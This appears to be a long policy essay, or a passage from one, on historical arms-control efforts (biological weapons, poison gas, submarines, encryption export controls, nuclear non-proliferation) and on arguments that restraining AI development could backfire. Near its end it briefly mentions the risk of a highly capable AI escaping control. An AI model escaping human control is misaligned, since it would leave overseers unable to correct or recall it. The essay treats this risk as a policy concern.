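CBW Events credits the convention with "a major part" in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators feared. The convention gave Thatcher and Bush grounds to confront Gorbachev, and it requires members to ban the weapons at home, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and buy equipment. But Nixon gave up the weapons before the convention existed, and the Soviet Union and South Africa built them after joining. A ban on a technology of high military value would be harder to sustain, so it would need verification that could expose a large programme before a country that broke the ban gained a decisive lead.

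The norm against using disease as a weapon is older than the convention and probably stronger. No government now admits to having biological weapons, whereas nuclear powers display their missiles in parades. This secrecy reduces the military value of biological weapons, because a country cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. A norm could restrain a more useful technology in the same way if people found using it as repugnant as spreading plague. Such a norm would be much weaker against a technology with many respectable uses, since a government could develop the military version without embarrassment.

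Low military value explains the American decision well but the Soviet programme poorly, because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still spent heavily on biological ones. It does help explain why the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons on a battlefield, though fear of retaliation probably mattered too. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s despite the Geneva Protocol, but in 1991 it did not use its biological weapons against a coalition that included three nuclear powers. If low military value is the main reason for restraint, the case offers little hope of restraining a weapon that would win wars.

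Technical difficulty explains Aum Shinrikyo's failure and some of the limits of small state programmes, but it did not stop the superpowers. Restraint is easier when a technology is hard to build. This gains time, but the protection weakens as knowledge spreads. The working group's chairman told delegates in August 2026 that AI had already helped design viruses not previously seen in nature.

These explanations reinforce one another, and nobody can measure how much each contributed. The weapons' low military value probably did most to make the ban possible, because the United States risked little by signing a treaty it could not verify. The norm and the law then made the weapons even less attractive. A ban on a more valuable weapon would be harder to establish, as the history of nuclear arms control suggests.

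| Heading | Biological weapons | Evidence against inevitability |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Low for the United States, which had nuclear weapons; the Soviet leaders thought it high | Weak to moderate |
| Feasibility | The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all produced weapons | Strong |
| Cause | Doubtful military use and fear of proliferation, later reinforced by the norm and the law | Moderate |
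| Substitutes | Nuclear weapons for the superpowers; conventional and chemical weapons for others | Weak |
| Verification | No inspectors; the Soviet Union hid most of its programme for 17 years | Weak |
| Duration | 57 years since Nixon's decision and 51 since the convention took effect | Strong for the United States, weak for the Soviet Union |
| Leakage | The Soviet Union expanded its programme, and Iraq and South Africa ran secret ones, but use in war has been very rare | Weak for development, fairly strong for use |

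## Restraint that failed, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons

Biological weapons had little military use, which made them fairly easy to give up. The inevitability argument is stronger when a technology proves useful or anyone can copy it. Governments failed to limit aerial bombing, poison gas in the First World War, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the spread of strong encryption. The history of nuclear weapons is harder to explain with that argument, because dozens of countries could build them and only nine have them.

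### Balloons and poison gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature", as the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* records. In a second declaration, they promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Both promises applied only in wars between countries that had made them.

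The five-year bombing ban expired in September 1905. By the time governments met again in 1907, airships had improved and the great powers had become more cautious about renouncing them. Of those powers, only Britain and the United States ratified a renewal, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, write that Germany attacked Liège from an airship in August 1914 despite the Hague prohibitions. But the first ban had lapsed and Germany had never accepted the second. Governments had renounced bombing from the air when it was barely possible and declined to do so again once it looked useful, as the inevitability argument would predict.

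Germany accepted the gas declaration but was evading its terms within three months of the start of the war. In October 1914 it fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops. The shells also contained shrapnel, so spreading gas was arguably not their sole purpose. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards French troops, killing or injuring about 6,000 of them. Germany answered protests by arguing that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

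Scharre and Lamberth think the generals were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know how little gas would help. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell, so a mistaken belief about a rival may have helped to start this race.

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead. Governments banned its use again in 1925, and in the Second World War the major powers hardly used it on the battlefield, although all had stockpiles. The main exception was Japan, which used it against China, which could not retaliate in kind.

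Limits on bombing collapsed in the same war. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw at once, arguing that the city was defended. It held back against Britain, which could bomb German cities in return, until lost German crews bombed central London by mistake on 24 August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation, and the Blitz followed.

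One reason for the difference is that anyone can tell when a ban on gas has been broken, whereas a rule against bombing near civilians is a matter of degree, and crews at the time could not aim well enough to keep it. Both sides also knew by then that gas would not win the war. The failure of 1915 does not show that gas was impossible to control, since a second rule worked much better once armies understood the weapon's limited value and feared reprisals.

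### Rules for submarines

The interwar rules on submarines failed mainly because submarines could not follow them and remain effective. A 1930 treaty required a submarine to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew "in a place of safety" before sinking the ship, unless it had refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not normally count, according to lagen.nu. The five main naval powers reaffirmed the rule in November 1936, and Germany joined later that month, as the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* shows.

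On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to obey the 1936 agreement, which barred submarines from attacking merchant ships without warning. That evening a U-boat sank the liner Athenia without warning, contrary to orders. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, on 1 October, announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats where possible. By 17 October German submarines had permission to attack any enemy merchant ship without warning, so the rule had lasted about six weeks. The United States abandoned it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the agreement by ordering attacks on neutral ships. It did not base his sentence on these violations, partly because Britain and the United States had used similar methods.

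A submarine had to surface to give a warning, where a merchant ship with one gun could sink it. It also had no room for the crew of a ship it sank. The rule let countries build submarines but forbade the most effective way of using them against trade. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could have agreed to attack only warships, though a country that depended on sinking its enemy's supplies would have had strong reason to break that rule too.

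### Encryption as a weapon of war

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Efforts to restrict it are the closest precedent for controlling software, because a program costs almost nothing to copy and can cross a border in seconds.

Governments had strong encryption largely to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to restrain this research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering institute that a talk on the subject could violate export law, but the speakers went ahead.

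The government had more success with sales. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer and might wait months to get it. In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for approved products with keys of no more than 40 bits. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key, the American government's own standard for unclassified data, has 65,536 times as many possible values and would have taken the same computer about 5,500 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a specialised machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

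In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government had not tried to stop it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and put a working program online.

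The engineer Philip Karn tested the same gap in court. The State Department had let him export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk with the code printed in it. He lost in 1996. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and won at trial and on appeal. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Sandy Harris, in a message to a cryptography mailing list reproduced in Reinhold's *On 40-bit encryption* (2014), thought Bernstein's case was the main reason the United States gave way. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) puts more weight on a campaign by companies and privacy groups, who could point to billions of dollars in projected losses and to foreign products that were just as strong.

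In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key for use in investigations. The following year the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. A user could generate fake blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 tries on average, and then make strongly encrypted calls that the government could not unlock. Hardly anyone bought the chip anyway. Blaze later wrote that storing keys centrally was incompatible with open-source software, and that the stored keys would have been a target for foreign spies.

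The Clinton administration loosened its limits on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the more lenient Commerce Department and offered to allow exports of stronger encryption if companies kept keys for the government. In 1998 it eased the limits on 56-bit products generally and backed away from its demand for keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Under rules that took effect in January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review.

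### What the encryption controls delayed

The controls did not keep strong encryption from people who were determined to have it. PGP was free, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* observes that the rules were already "increasingly ineffective" in the early 1990s. The controls had more effect on everyone else, and Diffie and Landau call them "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", even inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and did not want to develop two versions of a product or tell foreign customers that theirs was the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, at home as well.

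This result was useful to the NSA, though it looks wrong for a policy that officials defended as a way to catch terrorists and drug dealers. The agency's equipment had to select which messages to record in a fraction of a second. If ordinary people had encrypted their messages, even weakly, those worth reading would have been much harder to pick out.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay was. Diffie helped invent the technology and opposed the controls, so he is not a neutral judge of their effect. He and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into large systems, and later events suggest that this difficulty mattered a great deal. If the export rules had been the main obstacle, use should have risen rapidly after 2000, but according to Mozilla, encrypted pages first made up half of the pages its users loaded in late 2016. The rules probably held back strong encryption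 in mass-market products for several years, though not for the whole period before it became common.

The delay also had downsides. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and notes that weak "export-grade" options were still causing security flaws in 2015. The case supports the claim that a government cannot stop published software from reaching people who want it, but not the stronger claim that rules have no effect on when most people get it.

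### Kennedy's warning and the count today

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had tested them by then. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, so ten countries in total have made their own.

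Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and he said the number of nuclear powers would rise "unless we are successful". He was partly describing what would happen without restraint, so it would be unfair to treat his warning simply as a bad forecast. It still shows how natural it seemed at the time that countries would acquire such a powerful weapon once they could.

The spread has also slowed. Six countries had nuclear weapons by 1967, 22 years after the first test. Only four more acquired them in the following 59 years. Governments considered or began 31 to 38 weapons programmes in all, so 21 to 28 of them, roughly 70 per cent, never produced a bomb. Some were small studies that might have led nowhere, but Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iraq and Libya made serious efforts.

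### Why did so many programmes stop?

Obtaining the explosive material was a much bigger obstacle to building nuclear weapons than knowing how to design them. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from published sources, and by 1967 they had produced a design that experts thought would work. But only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a typical weapon uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent uranium-235. Producing 25 kilograms of this enriched uranium takes roughly 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and a couple of thousand early-model centrifuges running for a year. Plutonium, the alternative, requires a reactor and a plant to process the used fuel. More than four-fifths of the money for the wartime Manhattan Project went to the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only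 about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

Scarce material gives other governments time to notice a nuclear weapons programme and put pressure on the country. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops. He needed a plant to extract plutonium. Few countries could supply one, and he arranged to buy it from France. American officials noticed, pressed the suppliers, and warned Seoul that it was risking its alliance with the United States. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant the following year.

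American protection also helps explain why West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb, did not build one. But it cannot explain why neutral Sweden didn't either, and Britain and France built weapons despite being American allies.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five countries that had tested them before 1967 promise to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. It is hard to say how much the treaty achieved, since a government that had already decided against the bomb lost little by signing. But it does give members a standard reason to question each other's nuclear activities, and it provides inspectors who can do the questioning.

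Those inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, and only two major ones for other weapons. Inspectors can still miss a weapons programme. Iraq ran one in secret in the 1980s while they visited its declared sites, and governments gave the agency wider powers only after discovering it.

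Cost deterred some countries, but Pakistan and North Korea were poor and built nuclear weapons anyway. Cost seems to deter governments mainly when they have another way to feel safe.

### Where nuclear restraint failed

Some of the help meant for civil nuclear power was used to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had promoted such exports since 1953 under a programme called Atoms for Peace. Vermeer thinks the programme probably accelerated the spread of weapons, although it also led to many of the controls now in use. After the Indian test, the main exporters formed a group to coordinate what they would sell. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around such controls by taking centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North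 Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Promises to countries that give up nuclear weapons have lost credibility too. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader.

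The last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals has also lapsed. New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026.

RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) warns that a new arms race is possible. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, though "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump declined and asked for a new treaty that included China. The American official Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. China refuses to negotiate because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026).

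Other countries accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly in exchange for the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The end of New START makes that promise less believable, though it does not give any new country a bomb.

### What the failed rules lacked

| Rule | Physical bottleneck | Suppliers | Could others detect a breach? | What did those who complied get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration, 1899 | Little, for a country with a chemical industry | Each power made its own | Yes, but only after an attack | The hope that enemies would comply too |
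| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Shipyards, which the naval powers already had | Each power made its own | Usually, after a sinking | The same hope, while losing the submarine's main advantage |
| Encryption export controls | None once someone had published the code | Anyone with a copy | Rarely | Faster export approval for weak products |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | Often, before a country had a bomb | Civil nuclear technology and, for some, an ally's protection |

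Detecting a breach was not enough to maintain restraint. Everyone could see the gas at Ypres, but by then the only available response was to use gas as well. Nuclear programmes take years, so other governments can often act before a weapon exists.

A bottleneck was not enough either. Japan could have made its own plutonium bomb decades ago but has not, while Pakistan got around the export controls and built a bomb. They differed largely in how much each government thought it needed the weapon, which is why security guarantees matter. A rule against using a weapon can also survive without a bottleneck if the weapon adds little and the enemy can reply in kind, as with gas in the Second World War.

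Bottlenecks can weaken as technology improves. The first American enrichment plants were enormous and used a lot of electricity, but a centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building or underground. The public learned about Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002 from an exiled opposition group. Governments that rely on controlling scarce equipment, as the United States does when it restricts exports of AI chips, therefore have to keep checking whether the equipment is still scarce and hard to hide.

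## The backfire argument and its mechanisms

American limits on selling AI chips to China keep those chips scarce there, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own. If China ended up with more computing power than it would have had by buying American chips, the limits would have backfired. Critics have described other ways restraining AI could backfire. Work could move to less careful developers or to secret sites, a pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and large companies could gain too much power. In each case, the critic has to show that the total danger is greater with the rule than without it.

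### How much of its lead can a careful developer afford to lose?

Suppose two developers are competing to build a dangerous technology, and the more careful one has an 80 per cent chance of building it first. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful developer builds it first and 20 per cent if its rival does, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 per cent.

Now suppose a safety rule binds only the careful developer, cutting its risk to 6 per cent but slowing it down. If its chance of winning is now *p*, the overall risk is 6*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 14*p* per cent. This exceeds 12 per cent only if *p* is below 8/14, or about 57 per cent. The rule can therefore lower the careful developer's chance of winning by up to about 23 percentage points and still reduce the overall risk.

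The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Overall risk without the rule (per cent) | The rule backfires if the leader's chance falls below (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 57 |
| The rule cuts the leader's risk only to 9 per cent | 12 | 73 |
| The rival's risk is 40 per cent | 16 | 71 |
| The rival's risk is 12 per cent | 10.4 | 27 |
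| The rival is as careful as the leader was | 10 | It cannot backfire |
| The leader starts with a 95 per cent chance | 10.5 | 68 |
| The rule also leads the rival to cut its risk to 15 per cent | 12 | 33 |

A rule that barely improves safety can backfire if it slows the leader even slightly, and so can a good rule if the rival is reckless. If the rival's risk is 40 per cent, cutting the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 70 per cent is enough to make a good rule backfire. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so people who disagree about whether a slowdown would backfire may simply be guessing differently about how dangerous the rival is.

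The example assumes that only the first developer can cause a catastrophe. If later developers can too, the world faces the rival's risk even if the rival finishes second, so it matters less who finishes first.

### Displacement to less careful developers

Displacement makes a rule backfire only if enough of the restricted work moves to other firms, countries or hidden sites, and the people who take it over are sufficiently more dangerous than those who gave it up.

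Dario Amodei accepted this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He was less worried about displacement between Western companies, because one law can bind them all. He proposed using chip controls to widen the American lead. A country two years ahead could spend six months of that lead on safety and still finish first, though he conceded that the plan might be futile.

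A badly drafted law could still cause displacement within a country. If it covered only companies that say they are building human-level AI, it would bind those with safety teams and miss any competitor that described the same work as making ordinary software tools. A law that applied above a certain amount of computing power would avoid this problem.

Researchers have measured displacement closely in stem cell science. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos. Researchers could use federal money to study some existing cell lines, but none created after 9 August. The limits lasted until March 2009 and did not apply to private or state money.

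In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the effect by comparing later papers that cited early work on these cells with later papers that cited early work on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. The comparison suggests that American stem cell output was 35 to 40 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery.

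*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on the American total over the whole decade. US-based scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. But research became concentrated in the few states that funded it, above all California. States spent $250 million on it in 2007 alone. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

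In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) even found that the American share of papers rose from 22 per cent in 1998–2001 to 31 per cent in 2006–2008. The early figure is uncertain, since Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the field's first five years. Moon and Cho also found that American scientists fell behind in creating new cell lines, the work the policy targeted most directly, while scientists in permissive countries did more of it.

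*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article published in The Scientist while the limits were in force, claimed that they had increased stem cell funding and research worldwide by mobilising states, industry and philanthropists. Vakili and colleagues offer some support for this, citing interviews with scientists in China, India and Brazil who saw American reluctance as an opening for their own countries. But the publication studies compare countries and fields with one another, so they cannot show whether the world did more of this research than it would have done without the limits. Whether the limits backfired also depends on their purpose. The policy worked if Bush wanted to keep federal money away from the destruction of embryos, but it may have achieved little or made things worse if he wanted fewer people anywhere to destroy them.

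The case is good evidence that scientists will get around a limit on one source of funding, but weaker evidence about legal bans. Countries with restrictive laws or norms, such as Germany and Japan, together produced 11 per cent of embryonic stem cell papers but 28 per cent of other stem cell papers in the same period, so stricter restraint did reduce embryonic research at home. Much of the American research moved to elite universities rather than to careless laboratories. Frontier AI development would also be harder to move than a stem cell project, because a developer needs an enormous number of chips wherever it goes.

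### Overhang after a pause

A pause might delay AI but make progress more abrupt when it ends, a problem researchers call overhang. Chips and better training methods would build up while developers were barred from using them to train larger models, and developers would then use them all at once. In the Senate, Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually with releasing it all at once, which reflects a similar worry.

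A jump can occur only if chip production or research on methods continues during the pause, developers can quickly switch those resources to training, and the pause ends all at once. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of producing a model of a given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year. The table assumes that all of this decline comes from better methods and that the number of chips available for training doubles every year. It shows how much more effective computing power the first model after a two-year pause could use than the last model before the pause.

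| What continues during a two-year pause | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|
| Research on methods and production of chips | 64-fold (4² × 2²) |
| Research on methods only | 16-fold |
| Production of chips only | 4-fold |
| Neither | None |

Without the pause, developers would have reached the same 64-fold increase by the same date in smaller steps, so overhang does not make the eventual model more powerful than it would have been. But researchers and governments lose the warnings they would have had from the failures of the models in between. A pause backfires in this way only if losing those warnings does more harm than two extra years of preparation do good. A pause could do further harm if it bound only the leading companies, because their competitors would catch up and the race would restart with everyone closer together.

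The full jump is unlikely, since researchers discover many of their methods by training large models, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for training. But companies would still need chips to serve customers with existing models, and they could switch those chips to training on the day the pause ended. The proposal to let companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable has the same weakness, because they could suddenly expand research with the other 85 per cent if a government removed the cap overnight.

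Limiting chip production would shrink the stockpile, and limiting research would slow the improvement in methods, though a limit on research is harder to enforce because research doesn't depend on factories. A government could also end a pause gradually. If each new model could use at most four times as much effective computing power as the last, a 64-fold increase would take three steps, with time for tests between them.

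There is little direct evidence about overhang. Biologists resumed most recombinant DNA work in 1975 under graded precautions and no disaster followed, but they had stopped for only seven months.

### Entrenchment of large companies

Many regulations cost a small company nearly as much as they cost a large one. A $2 million compliance bill takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% at a company with $10 million. Large companies can also hire lobbyists to shape the rules, which critics call regulatory capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written in response to new technologies repeatedly "entrench incumbents" and discourage experiments. He would rather have judges apply old general principles, such as liability for harm.

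The best evidence on entrenchment comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies handle the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They visited more than 27,000 sites throughout 2018, using software that made their visits appear to come from France. In the week after the EU's GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent.

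Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018. In advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by about 25 per cent at first and was still 6 per cent higher at the end of the year. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery reflects the law, because regulators imposed no fines on this industry until late 2020. Sites had also been adding suppliers for years before the law, so some of the recovery may just be that trend continuing.

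Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut new app releases by 47 per cent. The apps that left had few users. The loss of new apps probably mattered more, because the number that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Nobody could predict which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged future successes along with failures.

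These estimates also lack a clean comparison group of unaffected apps, because the law covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU. Releases of new apps also began to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers who knew it was coming, and they point out that there was a similar fall in Apple's store.

Other studies mostly agree that small companies suffered more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the law cut the profits of exposed companies by 8 per cent on average and those of small technology companies by almost twice as much, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024), a review of 31 studies, finds modest gains in privacy alongside fewer start-ups and more concentrated markets. By contrast, *Data rule hanging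 over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) finds that the law reduced concentration in social media, although the effect became very weak after 2020.

Not every large company welcomed the law. A study sponsored by Amazon found that the GDPR had cut small firms' profits and reduced venture investment, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). Amazon's interest in weaker rules is a reason to treat the findings with caution, but its sponsorship also suggests that it did not see the law mainly as protection from competitors.

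Most of this evidence supports a jeopardy argument. The law was supposed to protect privacy and seems to have done so to some extent. Apps became less intrusive, though partly because of a trend that had begun earlier. Concentration would count as a backfire only if the danger was that a few companies held too much personal data, in which case Google's and Facebook's gains in 2018 made that danger worse for a while.

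Entrenchment could even make AI safer, because having fewer developers reduces the risk that the most optimistic of them will release something harmful. However, it also increases the risk that a few companies will control a technology everyone depends on. A law that applies only to the largest training runs would spare most small companies but would also discourage some of them from growing into rivals of the leaders.

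### Moving the work into secrecy

Developers may respond to a rule by hiding their work, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its germ weapons programme behind a civilian organisation after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Secrecy makes a rule backfire only if the hidden work is more dangerous than the work the rule prevents.

If the law requires safety tests only before a model goes on sale, an AI company might legally hide its best model by keeping it for internal use, where outsiders cannot see it fail. Lawmakers can remove the incentive to do this by applying the tests from the start of training, or by placing evaluators inside companies, as Amodei has proposed.

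Illegal projects are harder to deal with, but they are also harder to carry out at large scale. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 AI chips, including some 10,000 of a type banned from export to China. He concluded that someone must have smuggled those in or obtained them through a front company, and he thought governments should expect smuggling on that scale. A million chips would be much harder to smuggle because they would cost tens of billions of dollars. Secrecy therefore threatens a rule more when a small project can do great harm, and falling training costs make small projects more capable every year.

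### Chip controls and China's own supply

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded many people that the controls had failed or backfired. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes this case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He writes that DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model after spending $6 million on training, while its American competitors spent roughly $100 million. He adds that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. He also argues that the shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to learn to work more efficiently.

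Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had some important innovations but was on the same cost curve as everyone else's. If costs fall fourfold a year, any competent company can match a year-old model for a quarter of the price. The original controls also restricted only chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections to comply. DeepSeek reportedly acquired many H800s before the United States banned them in 2023, so its progress is partly evidence about the weaker original controls. American companies can also adopt the efficient methods that DeepSeek published, and they have more chips to use them on.

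Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That would support a backfire argument if the companies were Chinese, but he does not say whether they were. Even then, more research spending and patents would not show that the companies could make good chips in large numbers.

Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates a customer for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. But he expected the decisive period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030, so he considered China catching up that late almost irrelevant.

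Amodei doubted that Huawei could make competitive chips soon, partly because the United States also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2025 China was still far behind in computing power. Abiri himself reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

That figure suggests that the controls had not backfired by then, since without them Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers. It does not measure how much computing power China would have had in that case. The controls could still backfire later if they give Huawei the customers it needs to catch up. If the most dangerous AI arrives before Huawei catches up, the controls will have limited China's computing power when it mattered most, but if it takes twenty years, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chip supply for a temporary advantage.

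### Could racing backfire?

Abiri's main target is the claim that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that dropping them would make countries less secure, which is a backfire argument against deregulation. In his view, the case for racing depends on three premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast.

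He answers the first premise with evidence of how quickly leads shrink. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures are now old, and they probably exaggerate how much the gap closed, because scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum. A lead of a few months might also be enough if the first developer could use AI to speed up its own research.

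On the second premise, Abiri points out that China regulates too. Its July 2023 rules require security assessments for AI services offered to the public, and they reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. He also cites a British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision. Participating companies received authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual, and those that completed testing raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. This is weak evidence that regulation speeds up innovation, because better companies may have been more likely to complete the tests, and the scheme was compared with slower regulation rather than with no regulation. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small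 banks most.

Against the third premise, he argues that deregulation removes the tools needed to control specific dangers. He wants labels that show where an image came from, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of powerful models before release, because a highly capable AI that escapes control may be impossible to recall. These are good reasons to expect such rules to help, but they do not show how much danger deregulation would add. Displacement would also weaken some of the rules, since an American labelling law would not stop a Russian intelligence unit from running its own model.

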